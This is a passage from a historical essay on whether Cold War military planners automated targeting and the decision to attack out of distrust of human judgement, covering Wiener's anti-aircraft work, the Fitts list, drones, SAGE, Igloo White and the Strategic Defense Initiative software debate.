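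In his memoir, published more than a decade later, Wiener distinguished between the gunner who tracks the aircraft and the enemy pilot who flies it. Radar eventually made it possible, he wrote, "to eliminate the human element in gun pointing". But it did not seem "even remotely possible" to eliminate the human element in the enemy's behaviour, so a mathematical treatment of the whole problem had to include it. To do this, Wiener wanted to describe people and machines in the same terms. He chose mechanical terms because he and Bigelow understood the mechanics of gun pointing far better than the psychology.

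Wiener plainly welcomed removing people from tracking, in line with the work at Sperry and the Radiation Laboratory. He could not remove the enemy pilot, so he modelled the pilot's behaviour in order to hit the aircraft. Neither point concerns the officer who authorises firing, and Wiener's wartime papers do not show that he planned to pre-empt that officer's decision.

### From the enemy pilot to everyone

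Peter Galison, a historian of science at Harvard, argues that the project changed Wiener's idea of a human being. *The Ontology of the Enemy*, an interview (Najafi and Galison, 2003), contrasts three pictures of the enemy from the Second World War: the racialised, subhuman enemy of propaganda, the anonymous inhabitant of a city seen from a bomber, and Wiener's calculating opponent, whose moves a machine could model. The gunners could observe only how the aircraft moved, so Wiener treated pilot and aircraft together as one servomechanism, a "black box" in which only the behaviour matters.

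In Galison's account, Wiener then applied the same description to his own side's gunners. There is a measurable delay between a gunner's decision to turn the gun and his moving the control, and another before the gun turns. The description was then extended to people in general. A 1943 paper by Wiener, Bigelow and the physiologist Arturo Rosenblueth defined behaviour as purposeful if an observer may interpret it as directed to a goal, which covers a torpedo as well as a person. In November 1944, the psychologist Edwin Boring gave Wiener a list of 14 other mental abilities and asked whether they could be reduced to circuits in the same way.

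This matters to the historical argument because a decision to fire looks easier to hand over to a machine if it is only a relation between inputs and outputs. In 1950 the philosopher Richard Taylor objected that the definition of purpose was too loose to exclude anything, and that even a clock that happened to break down at midnight on New Year's Eve might count as purposeful. Wiener and a colleague accepted that a weighted roulette wheel was purposeful, but said that it was passive, whereas a guided missile actively corrects itself. Their answer distinguishes a missile from a roulette wheel, but not from an officer, who can ask whether the goal is a good one.

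Parts of Galison's account fit the wartime documents badly. He says that the predictor started with no data on each pilot and learned that pilot's habits during the run. This is fairly close to how the light-spot apparatus worked, although Wiener and Bigelow adjusted it to an individual using earlier runs. In the December test, however, Wiener predicted run 304 with weights from run 303, and in January he pooled the two. Galison also says that the machine seemed to anticipate intentions, and that administrators found its predictions uncanny even though they reached only a few seconds ahead. But Wiener told Weaver that he could not usefully predict deliberate evasion at 10,000 feet or more, because the path curved too much while the shell was in the air. He thought the flights worth predicting were those of pilots trying to go straight, and his model captured their wobble much better than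 it captured an opponent's deliberate evasion.

Mindell's history of control engineering raises a problem with the order of events in Galison's 1994 article on Wiener, which calls it "a short step" from the pilot as servomechanism to the gunner as servomechanism. Sperry was already calling its own crews "manual servo-mechanisms" around 1930, ten years before Wiener began thinking about enemy pilots. Mindell finds that the navy, Sperry, Bell Laboratories and MIT each had their own conception of the human role in a control system before the war. In a 1945 remark about alignment errors, George Philbrick observed that people "'track' during every conscious moment". He was on the distribution list for Wiener's reports, so they may have influenced him. The Sperry documents predate those reports, and they suggest that engineers learned to see people as feedback devices by designing jobs for their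 own side.

Andrew Pickering, a historian of science, accepts that cybernetics grew out of the anti-aircraft work and cites Galison for it. But in *The Birth of Cybernetics* he traces the 1943 paper's equal treatment of machines, animals and humans to Rosenblueth's thinking. Wiener's memoir gives this some support. Wiener and Bigelow knew that a feedback device with too much amplification swings back and forth ever more widely, and their gunnery work led them to ask Rosenblueth whether people ever did the same. Rosenblueth replied that patients with damage to the cerebellum, a part of the brain that coordinates movement, may show no tremor at rest but swing more and more widely when they reach for a glass. This clinical evidence, which had nothing to do with an enemy, convinced Wiener that feedback plays a large part in human movement.

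Pickering (2010), in *The Cybernetic Brain*, follows a British branch of cybernetics that worked on psychiatry, management and the arts. According to a review, *Cybernetics in Action*, this work took place more in settings such as R. D. Laing's psychiatric experiments and Joan Littlewood's theatre than in military institutions. This makes it hard to attribute a military purpose to every use of feedback, though it does not refute Galison's argument about Wiener.

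In *The Cybernetics Moment*, the historian Ronald Kline also traces cybernetics to efforts to build automatic anti-aircraft systems. But according to the Los Angeles Review of Books, he wants to counter technological determinism, the belief that a technology carries its social consequences within it, by showing which people and institutions took the ideas up. Wiener himself generally disparaged the way social scientists applied cybernetics, according to Technology and Society.

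Galison argues persuasively that the war encouraged Wiener to describe pilots, gunners and machines in one vocabulary. His argument is weaker if it means that Wiener started with the enemy pilot, or that the vocabulary stayed military after others adopted it. On either reading, the argument concerns how Wiener pictured people and does not establish who he thought should decide when a gun fires.

### The refusal of 1947

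After the war, a research scientist at a large aircraft company, which Triclot identifies as Boeing, asked Wiener for a copy of a paper he had written for the National Defense Research Committee. The scientist was working on guided missiles. Wiener refused, and The Atlantic Monthly published his reply in January 1947.

In *A Scientist Rebels*, Wiener (1947) wrote that the bombing of Hiroshima and Nagasaki had shown that "to provide scientific information is not a necessarily innocent act". He argued that the scientists who built the atomic bomb had put unlimited power into the hands of the people they least trusted to use it, and that spreading information about a weapon made its use practically certain. He thought guided missiles could serve only to kill foreign civilians indiscriminately and would do nothing to protect civilians at home. He said he would not publish future work that might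 do damage "in the hands of irresponsible militarists".

Wiener objected to the people who would command the missiles and to the targets they would choose. He did not complain that a missile would take a decision away from a person, and his warning about the speed of machines came later, in 1960. In the memoir's discussion of the atomic bomb, he was similarly alarmed by how few people would be deciding. Earlier wars had needed the sustained effort of millions of people, he wrote, whereas a few thousand could now threaten millions with destruction.

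The refusal soon caused him some embarrassment. Wiener had agreed to speak at a Harvard conference on computing machines, partly sponsored by the navy. He then turned down a semi-military computing project in California and felt that he could not consistently accept one such association and refuse another. With two weeks to go, he asked the organiser, Howard Aiken, to release him from the talk. Aiken struck Wiener's name from the programmes, which were already printed. Reporters asked Wiener whether this had to do with the Atlantic letter, and he said that it had. The memoir is unreliable on the timing, since it places the letter before the bombing of Hiroshima, which Wiener discusses in the letter.

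Wiener knew that he was withholding very little. The paper belonged to the government, and he told the company's scientist that he could protest only "pro forma" because anyone who tried hard enough could obtain it. Fenwick (1947), in *Pure Science*, a column in the left-wing paper Labor Action, called the refusal honourable but of limited use. In a 1947 passage reproduced by Radical Notes' *The Dilemma of a Scientist in the Age of Cybernetics*, Wiener wrote that suppressing the new techniques would only leave them to the "most irresponsible and most venal" engineers. He proposed instead to explain them to the public and to work in fields remote from war, such as physiology. He had no control over the wartime monograph on prediction. A publisher reprinted it with the government's permission, and in 1956 Wiener acknowledged that it still played an important part in American military research.

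## Why did military planners want to rely less on people?

The psychologists and engineers who studied weapon operators, and the officers who later planned around human limits, gave many reasons why planners might want fewer people operating a weapon. Distrust of human judgement was only one of them. Most concerned slow reactions, tiredness, danger and a shortage of trained people, and applied more to tracking and aiming than to the decision to attack. These sources are better evidence on this question than Wiener's papers, which contain little about it.

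### The operator as a component

During the war, two British researchers began describing gun operators in the terms engineers used for servomechanisms. Arnold Tustin, an electrical engineer, measured people working the controls of a gun turret. He reported in 1947 that he could account for most of their behaviour with a fairly simple equation relating the error they saw to the movement they made. Kenneth Craik, a Cambridge psychologist who died in 1945, argued in papers published after his death that people make separate corrections about twice a second, rather than correcting continuously as a motor does. Gaines (1969), in *Linear and Nonlinear Models of the Human Controller*, was still weighing the data behind continuous models against evidence that people behave discontinuously.

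A simplified model shows why an operator's delay matters. Suppose an operator turns a sight at a speed proportional to the error seen *d* seconds ago:

speed of sight = *K* × (error *d* seconds ago)

If the target crosses the sky at a steady *v* degrees per second, the sight ends up following it *v*/*K* degrees behind, where *K* is the strength of the correction. A larger *K* reduces this lag, but once *K* × *d* exceeds about 1.57, where *d* is the delay in seconds, the corrections arrive so late that the sight swings back and forth ever more widely. An operator with a delay of 0.3 seconds and a *K* of 2 trails a target moving at 4 degrees per second by 2 degrees. A motor with a delay of 0.03 seconds can correct ten times as strongly with the same margin of stability, and trails by only 0.2 degrees. Real operators can trail by less than 2 degrees because they learn to anticipate steady motion.

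Describing people this way did not commit anyone to removing them. Tustin used his results to suggest how to design controls that suited their users. In the United States, the psychologist Paul Fitts worked on similar problems for the Air Force's Aero Medical Laboratory. He organised his advice on designing controls around the idea of "man as a link in a control system".

Birmingham and Taylor, working at the Naval Research Laboratory, argued in *A Design Philosophy for Man-Machine Control Systems* (1954) that operators respond more precisely and consistently when their tasks are simpler. They concluded that designers should arrange the machinery so that a person "need act only as a simple amplifier", whose output is proportional to its input. On a simple hand-driven gun mount, an operator following an aircraft has to keep turning the wheel at the right speed even when the sight is on target.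 Birmingham and Taylor recommended "unburdening" the operator, which here would mean that the machine keeps the mount moving and the operator only nudges a control when an error appears. For machines that respond slowly, they also recommended "quickening", in which a display immediately shows the effect of a control movement.

This advice was about tracking, and they claimed it held "at least for short periods of activity". That covers a gunner who follows a bomber for a minute, but a radar operator may watch a nearly empty screen for hours.

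### What psychologists left to people

Fitts, Henneman and colleagues (1951), in *Human Engineering for an Effective Air-Navigation and Traffic-Control System*, asked more generally which jobs should go to people and which to machines. The ten psychologists, two of them from Air Force laboratories, were writing about air traffic control, not weapons. Their comparison of people and machines became known as the Fitts list. De Winter and Dodou (2011), in *Why the Fitts list has persisted throughout the history of function allocation*, found that researchers were still citing it sixty years later.

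| People were better at | Machines were better at |
|---|---|
| Detecting faint light or sound | Responding quickly and applying great force smoothly |
| Recognising patterns | Repetitive, routine tasks |
| Improvising | Storing information briefly, then erasing it completely |
| Remembering a great deal for years and recalling what is relevant | Deductive reasoning, including calculation |
| Inductive reasoning | Doing many things at once |
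| Exercising judgement | |

Fitts and colleagues used "judgement" to mean the ability to draw on similar experiences in an emergency that exactly matches none of them. A machine could try only the kinds of solution its designer had planned for. Tracking, predicting and aiming need the abilities they listed as machine strengths, while identifying a target and authorising an attack depend mostly on those they listed as human strengths. An officer who applied the list to an anti-aircraft battery in 1951 would have automated the guns and kept the person who gave permission to fire.

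However, the list compared people with "present-day machines", so it is a weak reason for keeping people once machines improve. In 2011, de Winter and Dodou pointed to computers that matched or surpassed people at chess and face recognition under some conditions. They also quoted a 1962 paper in which Fitts called the list "trivial and somewhat misleading" and argued that if psychologists understood how a person performed a function, engineers should be able to build a machine to do it as well or better. On that view, judgement stays with people only until someone can explain how it works. Anyone who thinks a person should authorise an attack even when a machine would judge as well needs a different argument, such as one about who is answerable for a death.

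The psychologists were also more sceptical of both people and automation than the list suggests. They warned that people who monitor automatic equipment become bored and inattentive and sometimes fall asleep, and that someone who has not been following events cannot take over intelligently in an emergency. They therefore wanted machines to monitor people, for example by making it impossible for a controller to assign two aircraft to the same block of space. The Human Factors and Ergonomics Society later called this "once radical notion" a cornerstone of system design, because it protects operators against rash decisions and blunders. The equivalent in a weapon would be a device that limits human judgement by blocking forbidden attacks but cannot start an attack itself.

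### The reasons, one by one

Planners' reasons for relying less on people apply to different steps of an attack. Most of these reasons can be met while a person still decides whether to engage a target.

| Reason | Steps it gives reason to automate | A remedy that keeps people deciding |
|---|---|---|
| Reaction time | Track, predict, aim; also authorise, if an attack lasts only seconds | Decide in advance, as Hill did for the coastal gun belt |
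| Tracking error | Track | Better controls and displays |
| Fatigue and fear | Detect, track | Relief crews, or crews at a distance |
| Too many targets at once | Detect, identify, track; also authorise, if attacks arrive together | More operators |
| Shortage of personnel | Detect, identify | Recruitment and training |
| Risk to crews | None by itself | Remote control |
| Cut communications | Every step after the link fails, including authorise | Stronger links, or a rule to hold fire |
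| Doubt that people will obey | Authorise, fire | Discipline and selection |

One concern was human reaction time. Fitts and colleagues cited a 1947 experiment in which researchers blindfolded and disoriented pilots in flight, then let them see again and asked them to level the aircraft. The pilots took an average of 1.55 seconds to begin moving the controls when they had only instruments, and 1.35 seconds when they could see the ground. *United States Air Force Unmanned Aircraft Systems Flight Plan 2009-2047* (2009) also listed "speed of reaction" among the ways human physiology limits a mission.

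**Tracking error** concerned Birmingham and Taylor, and Wiener before them. It is the best-measured reason for relying less on people and the one least connected to the decision to attack.

One reason was operators' fatigue and fear. In 1945, Ivan Getting complained about their "battle fever". Colonel Eric Mathewson, who led the Air Force's task force on unmanned aircraft, raised fatigue in 2009 but had a different solution. According to Air & Space Forces Magazine, he praised the ground control station because in it he "can always have a fresh crew", as people can change shifts while the aircraft stays in the air.

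One reason was that people might face too many targets at once. Fitts and colleagues wrote that a person using the highest intellectual abilities is "essentially a one-channel computer" who can attend to only one problem at a time, and that the only solution was to add more people. They were less sure that machines cope better when overloaded. Automatic telephone exchanges had broken down completely in disasters when, in the opinion of people who knew them, human operators would have got at least some calls through. By 2009, the U.S. Air Force was warning that other countries might overwhelm expensive weapons with large numbers of small drones.

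**Shortage of personnel.** Sperry had already cited a lack of trained crews before the war. In the U.S. Air Force's plan, unmanned aircraft partly caused the shortage. More drones produced more video, and the service could not train analysts fast enough to keep up. It had also created a new crew position to handle the growing flow of information. It was therefore exploring research into automating the analysts' most laborious work, and it expected that letting one crew control several aircraft would cut the operators needed for transit flights by up to 40 per cent.

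One reason was the risk to crews. The U.S. Air Force wrote that unmanned aircraft could enter defended airspace "without exposing a crew" to the risks of doing so. This is probably the easiest reason to defend, but it only justifies moving the crew out of the aircraft, since a pilot on another continent can still make every decision.

**Lost communications.** The same plan warns that "there is never a 100 percent guarantee" that a signal will arrive. A weapon that must keep attacking after losing contact has to choose targets itself or follow a choice someone made earlier, so the risk of losing contact bears directly on who makes the engagement decision. But the service's immediate answer was spare communication paths and better satellite terminals.

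**Doubt that people will obey.** Planners' own words offer little evidence that they wanted to rely less on people because they doubted people would obey. In the 1969 speech discussed below, General William Westmoreland said that people were questioning the Army's "pillars of discipline", but he also expressed confidence in his soldiers and justified automation on other grounds. The best evidence for this motive comes from a historian's study of pilots, which is part of the history of pilotless aircraft.

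### From the automated battlefield to "perceive and act"

General Westmoreland, the Army's chief of staff and a former commander of American forces in Vietnam, spoke to an association of Army supporters in October 1969. In *Gen. Westmoreland on the Army of the Future*, he predicted that data links, computers and automated fire control would locate, track and target enemy forces "almost instantaneously". He said the Army was no more than ten years away from this automated battlefield, and he was confident that Americans would applaud developments that "replace wherever possible the man with the machine".

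That phrase fits the historical argument well, but Westmoreland was thinking mainly of infantrymen. American units in Vietnam had plenty of guns and helicopters but could not find the enemy, so commanders used more and more of their infantry to search. Westmoreland wanted sensors, which the Army was already using there, to take over much of the searching. If artillery could hit whatever the sensors found, fewer troops would be needed to pin the enemy down. He compared this to saving manpower in a factory. The system he described would assist "the tactical commander in making sound and timely decisions", so the commander would still decide. However, if finding and firing both take almost no time, the commander becomes the slowest part of the attack.

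Other Army planners looked at work closer to that decision. *Automated Intelligence for the Tactical Army, 1980/90* (U.S. Army Advanced Materiel Concepts Agency, May 1969) explored computers that could "supplement or replace" the main functions of intelligence analysts in the field. Analysts help identify targets, so automating their work would affect the evidence a commander acts on.

John Boyd, an American fighter pilot, gave speed a more central role in the ideas he developed in military briefings from the 1970s onwards. He described combat as a repeated cycle of observing, orienting, deciding and acting, often called the OODA loop. A side that completes the cycle faster can act before its opponent has understood the previous move, so the opponent keeps responding to a situation that has already changed.

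The cycle resembles feedback control because each action changes what the fighter observes next. But a servomechanism works towards a goal that someone else has set, whereas Boyd's fighter also has to work out what is happening and decide what to do. Boyd particularly emphasised orienting, which means interpreting observations in the light of experience, culture and new information. A fighter who acts quickly on a mistaken interpretation gains little, so Boyd's theory fits poorly with the claim that planners regarded people merely as slow components.

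In 2009, the U.S. Air Force expected that by 2047 machines could complete the whole cycle of observing, orienting, deciding and acting in microseconds or nanoseconds, turning it into a "perceive and act" vector. This compresses orienting and deciding, the two steps in which a person would identify a target and judge whether to attack it. The Air Force also expected that people would increasingly be "on the loop", monitoring the execution of certain decisions, and that advances in artificial intelligence would let machines make combat decisions without necessarily needing human input.

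The plan contains the clearest evidence in these documents that planners considered automating the engagement decision itself. But under the plan, political and military leaders would first have to resolve legal and ethical questions, including who would be responsible for mistakes, before machines were given the authority to kill. Commanders would set the degree of autonomy for each kind of mission, and people could override the machine instantaneously, although a person who takes a fifth of a second to react cannot stop a decision that takes a microsecond. The main argument for speed was also about the enemy, since the service said it needed this capability to counter adversaries who were seeking automation.

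The supervisor's job in this plan is close to the monitoring that Fitts and colleagues had warned against in 1951.

The plan was a forecast, and it did not last long as policy before the U.S. Air Force's *RPA Vector* superseded it in February 2014. In Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Keeping the Human Involved*, Colonel Brandon Baker, who directed the service's work on remotely piloted aircraft, still wanted to move people from "in" to "on" the loop, with one pilot supervising a fleet of small drones instead of flying a single aircraft. He said that a human would still make the decisions on airstrikes. By the definitions used here, that pilot is out of the loop for steering but in the loop for attacks.

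### Budgets, rivalry and the pilotless aircraft

Planners may have bought these machines for reasons other than the ones they gave. A service that wants money for a new weapon has good reason to emphasise the human weaknesses it would overcome, as Getting did when he sought priority for the Mark 56.

Both the 1969 speech and the 2009 plan contain signs of such interests. Westmoreland complained that while the Navy developed sonar and air forces developed radar, the Army's means of finding targets had barely advanced since the First World War. He promised that the Army would "again lead the way" and asked industry for help. The U.S. Air Force timed its proposed drones to the planned retirement of existing aircraft, when money for replacements becomes available. It also called for a public affairs strategy to publicize its achievements with unmanned aircraft. Fascination with technology probably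 mattered too. In Bächle and Bareis's collection, Jennifer Rooke, a retired Air Force intelligence officer, places Boyd's cycle in a history of American airpower's pursuit of technological superiority since the early twentieth century.

The American military services have been trying to build pilotless aircraft for over a century, which makes these aircraft useful for comparing the explanations. If distrust of people were the main reason for adopting them, interest should have been fairly steady, since pilots always got tired and were slower than machines.

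The actual history is much less regular. *Automating Violence* (McKinnon, 2022), a history of American drones up to 1970, describes "fits and starts", with different people wanting pilotless aircraft for different purposes. The Army and Navy worked on them during the First World War, and the inventor Charles Kettering's "robot airplane" was tested in secret in 1942. In 1946 Army airmen operated drones during the atomic tests at Bikini Atoll. According to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Roadmap for Robotics*, the Air Force then flew unmanned B-17 bombers to collect radioactive material after atomic explosions, but later neglected unmanned aircraft for long periods.

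The danger to crews easily explains the atomic flights, but the neglect is hard to attribute to a constant distrust of pilots. Money, technical failures and the preferences of an air force led by pilots could each have produced the neglect, so it does not show which of these explanations is right. Commercial interest also played a part. In the 1960s the manufacturer Gyrodyne promoted its QH-50 unmanned helicopter in pamphlets that advertised its "multi-mission capabilities" and showed it carrying various weapons.

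McKinnon argues that drones appealed to planners because pilots seemed to be "limited instruments of war". He rejects the idea that drones spread because they worked well, since technical faults often made them disappointing. His argument supports the claim that planners wanted to rely less on people, but the limits he describes are mostly political. Pilots died, and their grieving families could turn the deaths into a public issue. Some pilots gave up information after capture, and others turned against the war. McKinnon devotes a chapter to the crisis of 1960, when the Soviet Union shot down an American U-2 spy plane and captured its pilot, Francis Gary Powers. An uncrewed aircraft would have left the Soviet Union with no prisoner, whereas a faster pilot would not have solved that problem.

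Replacing the pilot with a remote operator removes the risk that the pilot will be killed or captured, but not the risk that the operator will disobey. The operator still sees the target and can object, and some drone operators have become whistleblowers and joined the movement against drone warfare.

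## Did Cold War systems take over the decision to attack?

The people who approved an attack in the largest computerised systems of the Cold War usually saw only a symbol on a screen, unlike drone operators. Some plans would have left no time for anyone to approve an attack. Whether these systems took over the decision depends on what happened between the sensor and the weapon, and at which points a person could still refuse.

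### SAGE, the semi-automatic air defence

The US Air Force built SAGE, the Semi-Automatic Ground Environment, to defend North America against Soviet bombers carrying nuclear weapons. It divided the country into about two dozen sectors, each run from a concrete blockhouse called a direction centre. More than a hundred officers and airmen worked in each centre, most of them at consoles connected to a computing system with almost 60,000 vacuum tubes.

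IBM's *Introduction to AN/FSQ-7* (1959), a manual for the SAGE computer, describes what the machine did. An Air Force film, which Earnest, Wong and Edwards (1998), in *Vigilance and Vacuum Tubes*, a public lecture, played to their audience, follows an imaginary raid and names the people involved. Together they give this sequence:

1. Radars sent their readings to the computer over telephone lines. The computer placed them all on one map and calculated the position and speed of every aircraft.
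2. The computer compared each track with the flight plans that pilots had filed. Aircraft that returned the right coded signal needed no further checking. Operators in an identification room judged whether the remaining tracks were hostile.
3. A senior director and a senior weapons director assessed the threat. A weapons director then decided to send interceptors.
4. The computer worked out the interceptors' course and transmitted it to them directly, while an intercept director supervised.
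5. The interceptors locked on to the bombers and fired their rockets.

People could stop the attack at every step after the first, as the designers intended. Everett, Zraket and Bennington, who had helped to build the system, wrote in their 1957 paper *Sage* that operators were needed above all for "tactical judgments such as aircraft identification or weapons deployment and commitment". They also thought that people recognised some patterns faster than any computer of the time. This division of work explains the "semi" in the system's name, and it closely follows the one Fitts and his fellow psychologists had recommended in 1951.

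There was time for these judgements because a bomber flying at 600 miles per hour takes half an hour to cover 300 miles, and radar aircraft, ships and offshore platforms extended the system's radar coverage well beyond the coast. The computer worked on a much shorter cycle, redrawing the displays every two and a half seconds and running each of its air-defence routines at least once a minute.

Two features of SAGE complicate this picture. It could also direct unpiloted missiles, including the Air Force's BOMARC, according to FAS's *Strategic Air Defense*. A missile has no pilot who can look at the target and hold fire, so the officer who committed it made the last decision. The computer also controlled what the officers saw by filtering the data for each console, and it could force urgent displays onto a screen. It could even reject an operator's command. An aircraft came to the identification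 room's attention largely because it had failed an automatic check, so an error in a flight plan could make an airliner a suspect before anyone had looked at it.

Another account from FAS lists "assigning targets" among the manual jobs that SAGE's data processing replaced. This seems to conflict with the film, in which officers assign the targets. Most likely, officers made the assignments using the computer's calculations, such as where an interceptor could meet a bomber. Everett and his co-authors mention predicted interception points among the displays that helped operators decide.

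IBM gave speed as a motive for automation, calling the older manual system "completely inadequate" because aircraft had become so much faster. There was also some basis for distrusting people. Edwards described the Ground Observer Corps, in which up to 305,000 volunteers watched the sky with binoculars and reported airliners and birds as Soviet bombers. Commanders ignored the volunteers, but their job was to detect aircraft, not to decide on an attack.

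Edwards also gave reasons that had nothing to do with human weakness. The project began in 1944 as a flight simulator at MIT's Servomechanisms Laboratory. Its leader, Jay Forrester, turned it into a fast digital computer called Whirlwind, which by 1949 was so expensive that the Navy's research office was about to cut its budget by some 90 per cent. Forrester looked for new sponsors and uses. Then the Soviet Union tested an atomic bomb, the public demanded protection, and the Air Force adopted Whirlwind for air defence, even though its own strategy was to destroy Soviet bombers on the ground, which would have left SAGE little to do. The finished system cost between 4 and 12 billion dollars at prices of around 1960. The Computer History Museum's *A SAGE Defense* points out that by the time the system was fully operational in 1963, missiles had replaced bombers as the main threat.

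Volmar (2019), in *The Computer in the Garbage Can*, counts nearly two dozen military command systems that the Air Force started in the late 1950s, most of them derived from SAGE in some way.

### Igloo White and the trucks nobody saw

North Vietnam supplied its forces in the south along the Ho Chi Minh Trail, a network of jungle roads through Laos. From 1967 to 1972 the US Air Force tried to find the supply trucks with a sensor system called Igloo White. The system was already running when Westmoreland predicted an automated battlefield. Aircraft dropped microphones and vibration detectors along the roads, and other aircraft circled overhead and relayed the signals to a computer centre at Nakhon Phanom in Thailand.

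The calculation there was similar to an anti-aircraft predictor's. Suppose two sensors stand 200 metres apart beside a road, and the second responds 24 seconds after the first. Whatever passed them was moving at about 30 kilometres per hour. If a bomber needs five minutes to arrive, the target should by then be 2.5 kilometres farther on. This result depends on the driver keeping going, much as calculations by wartime directors depended on a pilot flying straight.

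Edwards opens *The Closed World* with this system. In his account, the centre radioed coordinates to jets, whose navigation computers guided them to a square on the map. The centre's computers could also control bomb release, so a pilot might only sit and watch. The process normally took no more than five minutes, and usually no American saw the target.

In *Moving targets and violent geographies*, a history of remote warfare, Gregory quotes the officer responsible for the system on why it used area weapons such as napalm and cluster bombs. The sensors were "listening – not viewing – devices" and could not pinpoint each truck, so the crews bombed the zone where the trucks were expected to be.

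People had several chances to stop such an attack. Analysts at the centre judged whether a pattern of signals meant a convoy, controllers assigned the aircraft, and a crew could refuse to bomb. American officials also restricted where aircraft could strike in Laos, so they gave part of the permission in advance for whole areas, as Hill's rules had done for the English coast. But once the coordinates arrived, a jet crew at night had almost no way to check them. AC-130 gunship crews were better able to check their targets because they searched for trucks with their own infrared and low-light equipment. They accounted for a large share of the trucks reported destroyed.

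Crews could know little about what they hit even when no computer was involved. Gregory cites a 1972 New York Times report that the crews of B-52s, conventional bombers that struck from more than five miles up, knew next to nothing about their targets and were not curious about them.

The results were poor, although for years the figures made them look good. According to Edwards, the Air Force claimed to have destroyed more than 35,000 trucks. In 1971 a Senate subcommittee reported that the previous year's claims greatly exceeded the number of trucks the American embassy believed existed in all of North Vietnam. Intelligence analysts reportedly discounted the claims by as much as three-quarters. Daytime photographs showed so few wrecks that airmen joked about a "Great Laotian Truck Eater" that ate them overnight. The North Vietnamese set off the sensors with recordings of engines, and in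 1972 they were able to mount a major offensive with tanks and artillery. Edwards puts the cost at close to a billion dollars a year. Over five years, that comes to more than 100,000 dollars per truck claimed, and far more per truck actually destroyed.

A feedback system has to measure its error. Igloo White could barely do so, because a sensor's signal stopped whether bombs had destroyed the truck, the driver had switched off the engine, or bombs had destroyed the sensor itself.

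*Drone Form and Techno-Futurities* (Ganguly, 2024) quotes a 1972 speech in which the Vietnam veteran Eric Herter warned of future wars that "will not produce My Lais", a reference to the village where American soldiers massacred hundreds of civilians in 1968. He predicted that computers and weapon systems would instead attack whole populations, and that no bond of humanity would remain between enemies.

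Joseph Weizenbaum, the MIT computer scientist who wrote ELIZA, turned such worries into an argument about computers in general. ELIZA imitated a psychotherapist in typed conversation, and he was alarmed by how readily people confided in it. *Computer Power and Human Reason* (1976) separates deciding from choosing. Deciding, in his sense, is calculation, which a machine can do once someone has supplied the rules. Choosing requires judgement, which people acquire by living a human life among others. He concluded that computers ought not to perform some tasks even if they can. By this distinction, a computer can calculate where a truck will be, but authorising an attack is a choice that requires judgement.

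He also argued that no one was answerable for what the large military programs produced. Many programmers had modified these programs over many years, until nobody understood them as a whole. Officers in Vietnam nevertheless used computer output to determine which areas they could legitimately bomb, and each of them could say that the computer had produced the answer.

John McCarthy, one of the founders of artificial intelligence, called Weizenbaum's book "moralistic and incoherent". Weizenbaum's distinction between judgement and calculation does have a weak point, since anyone who thinks judgement is a kind of calculation will not accept it. That objection does not affect the argument about responsibility, which requires only that people act on results that none of them can check, as Igloo White's crews did every night.

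### Missile defence and the President

In March 1983 President Reagan made ending the threat of ballistic missiles a national goal. This led to the Strategic Defense Initiative (SDI), a research programme that critics called Star Wars. A Pentagon study of April 1984, held by the Reagan Library (2025), sketched defences for each phase of a missile's flight, beginning with the boost phase, when the missile's rockets are still burning.

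The boost phase is the best time to attack a missile, because the burning engines are easy to detect and the missile has not yet released its warheads and decoys. A panel of the Union of Concerned Scientists, which was critical of the Star Wars plan, argued that a shield over the whole population depended on attacking missiles in this phase. Time's *A panel shoots down Star Wars* reports the panel's estimate that as many as 60 million Americans could die if only 5 per cent of Soviet missiles got through.

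The boost phase is also very short. Large Soviet missiles burned for about five minutes. Suppose that satellites need one minute to detect and confirm a launch, and that an interceptor needs two minutes to reach the missile. That leaves two minutes for everything else, including finding the President. If a thousand missiles rise together, the defence has to engage more than eight per second in those two minutes, too many for anyone to approve each interception. Engineers also expected that the Soviet Union could build rockets that burned out in about a minute, which would leave no time.

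Senators raised this question with the officials in charge on 25 April 1984, at a hearing recorded in the Senate Committee on Foreign Relations' *Strategic defense and anti-satellite weapons* (1984). The witnesses included George Keyworth, the President's science adviser; Robert Cooper, head of the Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA); and Lieutenant General James Abrahamson, director of SDI. According to press accounts, they acknowledged that a boost-phase defence might have to react so quickly that a computer would trigger it. Senator Paul Tsongas asked whether anyone had told the President that he was out of the decision-making process. Keyworth answered that he certainly had not.

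Senator Joseph Biden then asked what would happen if the President made a mistake and provoked a Soviet attack. Cooper suggested that the technology might prevent the President from making such a mistake. Biden replied that Cooper had convinced him that he did not want Cooper running the programme.

Cooper's suggestion is the closest any official in this history comes to the motive claim, because he treated the highest commander's judgement as a source of error that engineers could remove. But he was improvising an answer to a hostile question, and the witnesses gave the shortage of time as their reason for using a computer.

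A defender of the plan could also point out that a boost-phase weapon targets an unoccupied rocket, so firing it by mistake would not destroy a city, as a mistaken nuclear launch would. And the President could decide in advance, by switching the system on during a crisis. But an automatic defence might fire at a peaceful space launch, or because of a sensor glitch, while both sides were on high alert. Even after the President had decided that there was a crisis, a computer would determine whether an attack had begun.

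### The dispute over software

Computer scientists argued mostly about whether such a system could work. Their quarrel had begun with a different programme. DARPA's *Strategic Computing* (October 1983) set out a plan to develop artificial intelligence for military use. The programme's budget was due to rise from 50 million dollars to 95 million in one year, according to a trade-press report that Newman posted to an online discussion group (*Strategic Computing in Electronic News 3/19/84*, 1984). Its projects included a driverless land vehicle and an electronic assistant for fighter pilots. Roland's history of the programme, *Strategic Computing* (2002), covers both. The plan also cited missile defence as an extreme case, in which people would probably have to rely almost entirely on automated systems.

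Computer Professionals for Social Responsibility (CPSR) responded in 1984 with an assessment by Severo Ornstein, Brian Smith and Lucy Suchman. Suchman later briefed the United Nations on autonomous weapons. The three argued that artificial intelligence of that period worked in narrow fields where experts could write down the rules, whereas war constantly produces situations that no one has written rules for. Faster computers would apply the same incomplete rules more quickly, without the common sense that tells a person when a rule does not fit. The military wanted automation because battle is confusing and fast, but the three expected it to fail in those conditions. *From closed world discourse to digital utopianism* (Finn and DuPont, 2020) covers CPSR's early years.

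Officials replied that people and computers would collaborate in controlling weapons. That fairly describes an assistant that advises a pilot, but it does not answer the criticism of missile defence, where DARPA itself expected people to have very little to do. Jon Jacky, a critic of both programmes, calls the Defense Department's responses "blustering" in *Against artificial intelligence in weapons* (2023), a guide to his own articles from the 1980s. Edwards also joined the critics with a February 1985 article in The Nation, which Kreitner revisits in *A Warning From the Past About the Dangers of AI* (2025).

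David Parnas was harder to dismiss as an opponent of the military because he was a software engineer who had long worked on Navy projects and sat on the panel that advised SDI on its computers. He resigned from the panel in June 1985 and explained why in a set of short essays, *Software Aspects of Strategic Defense Systems*.

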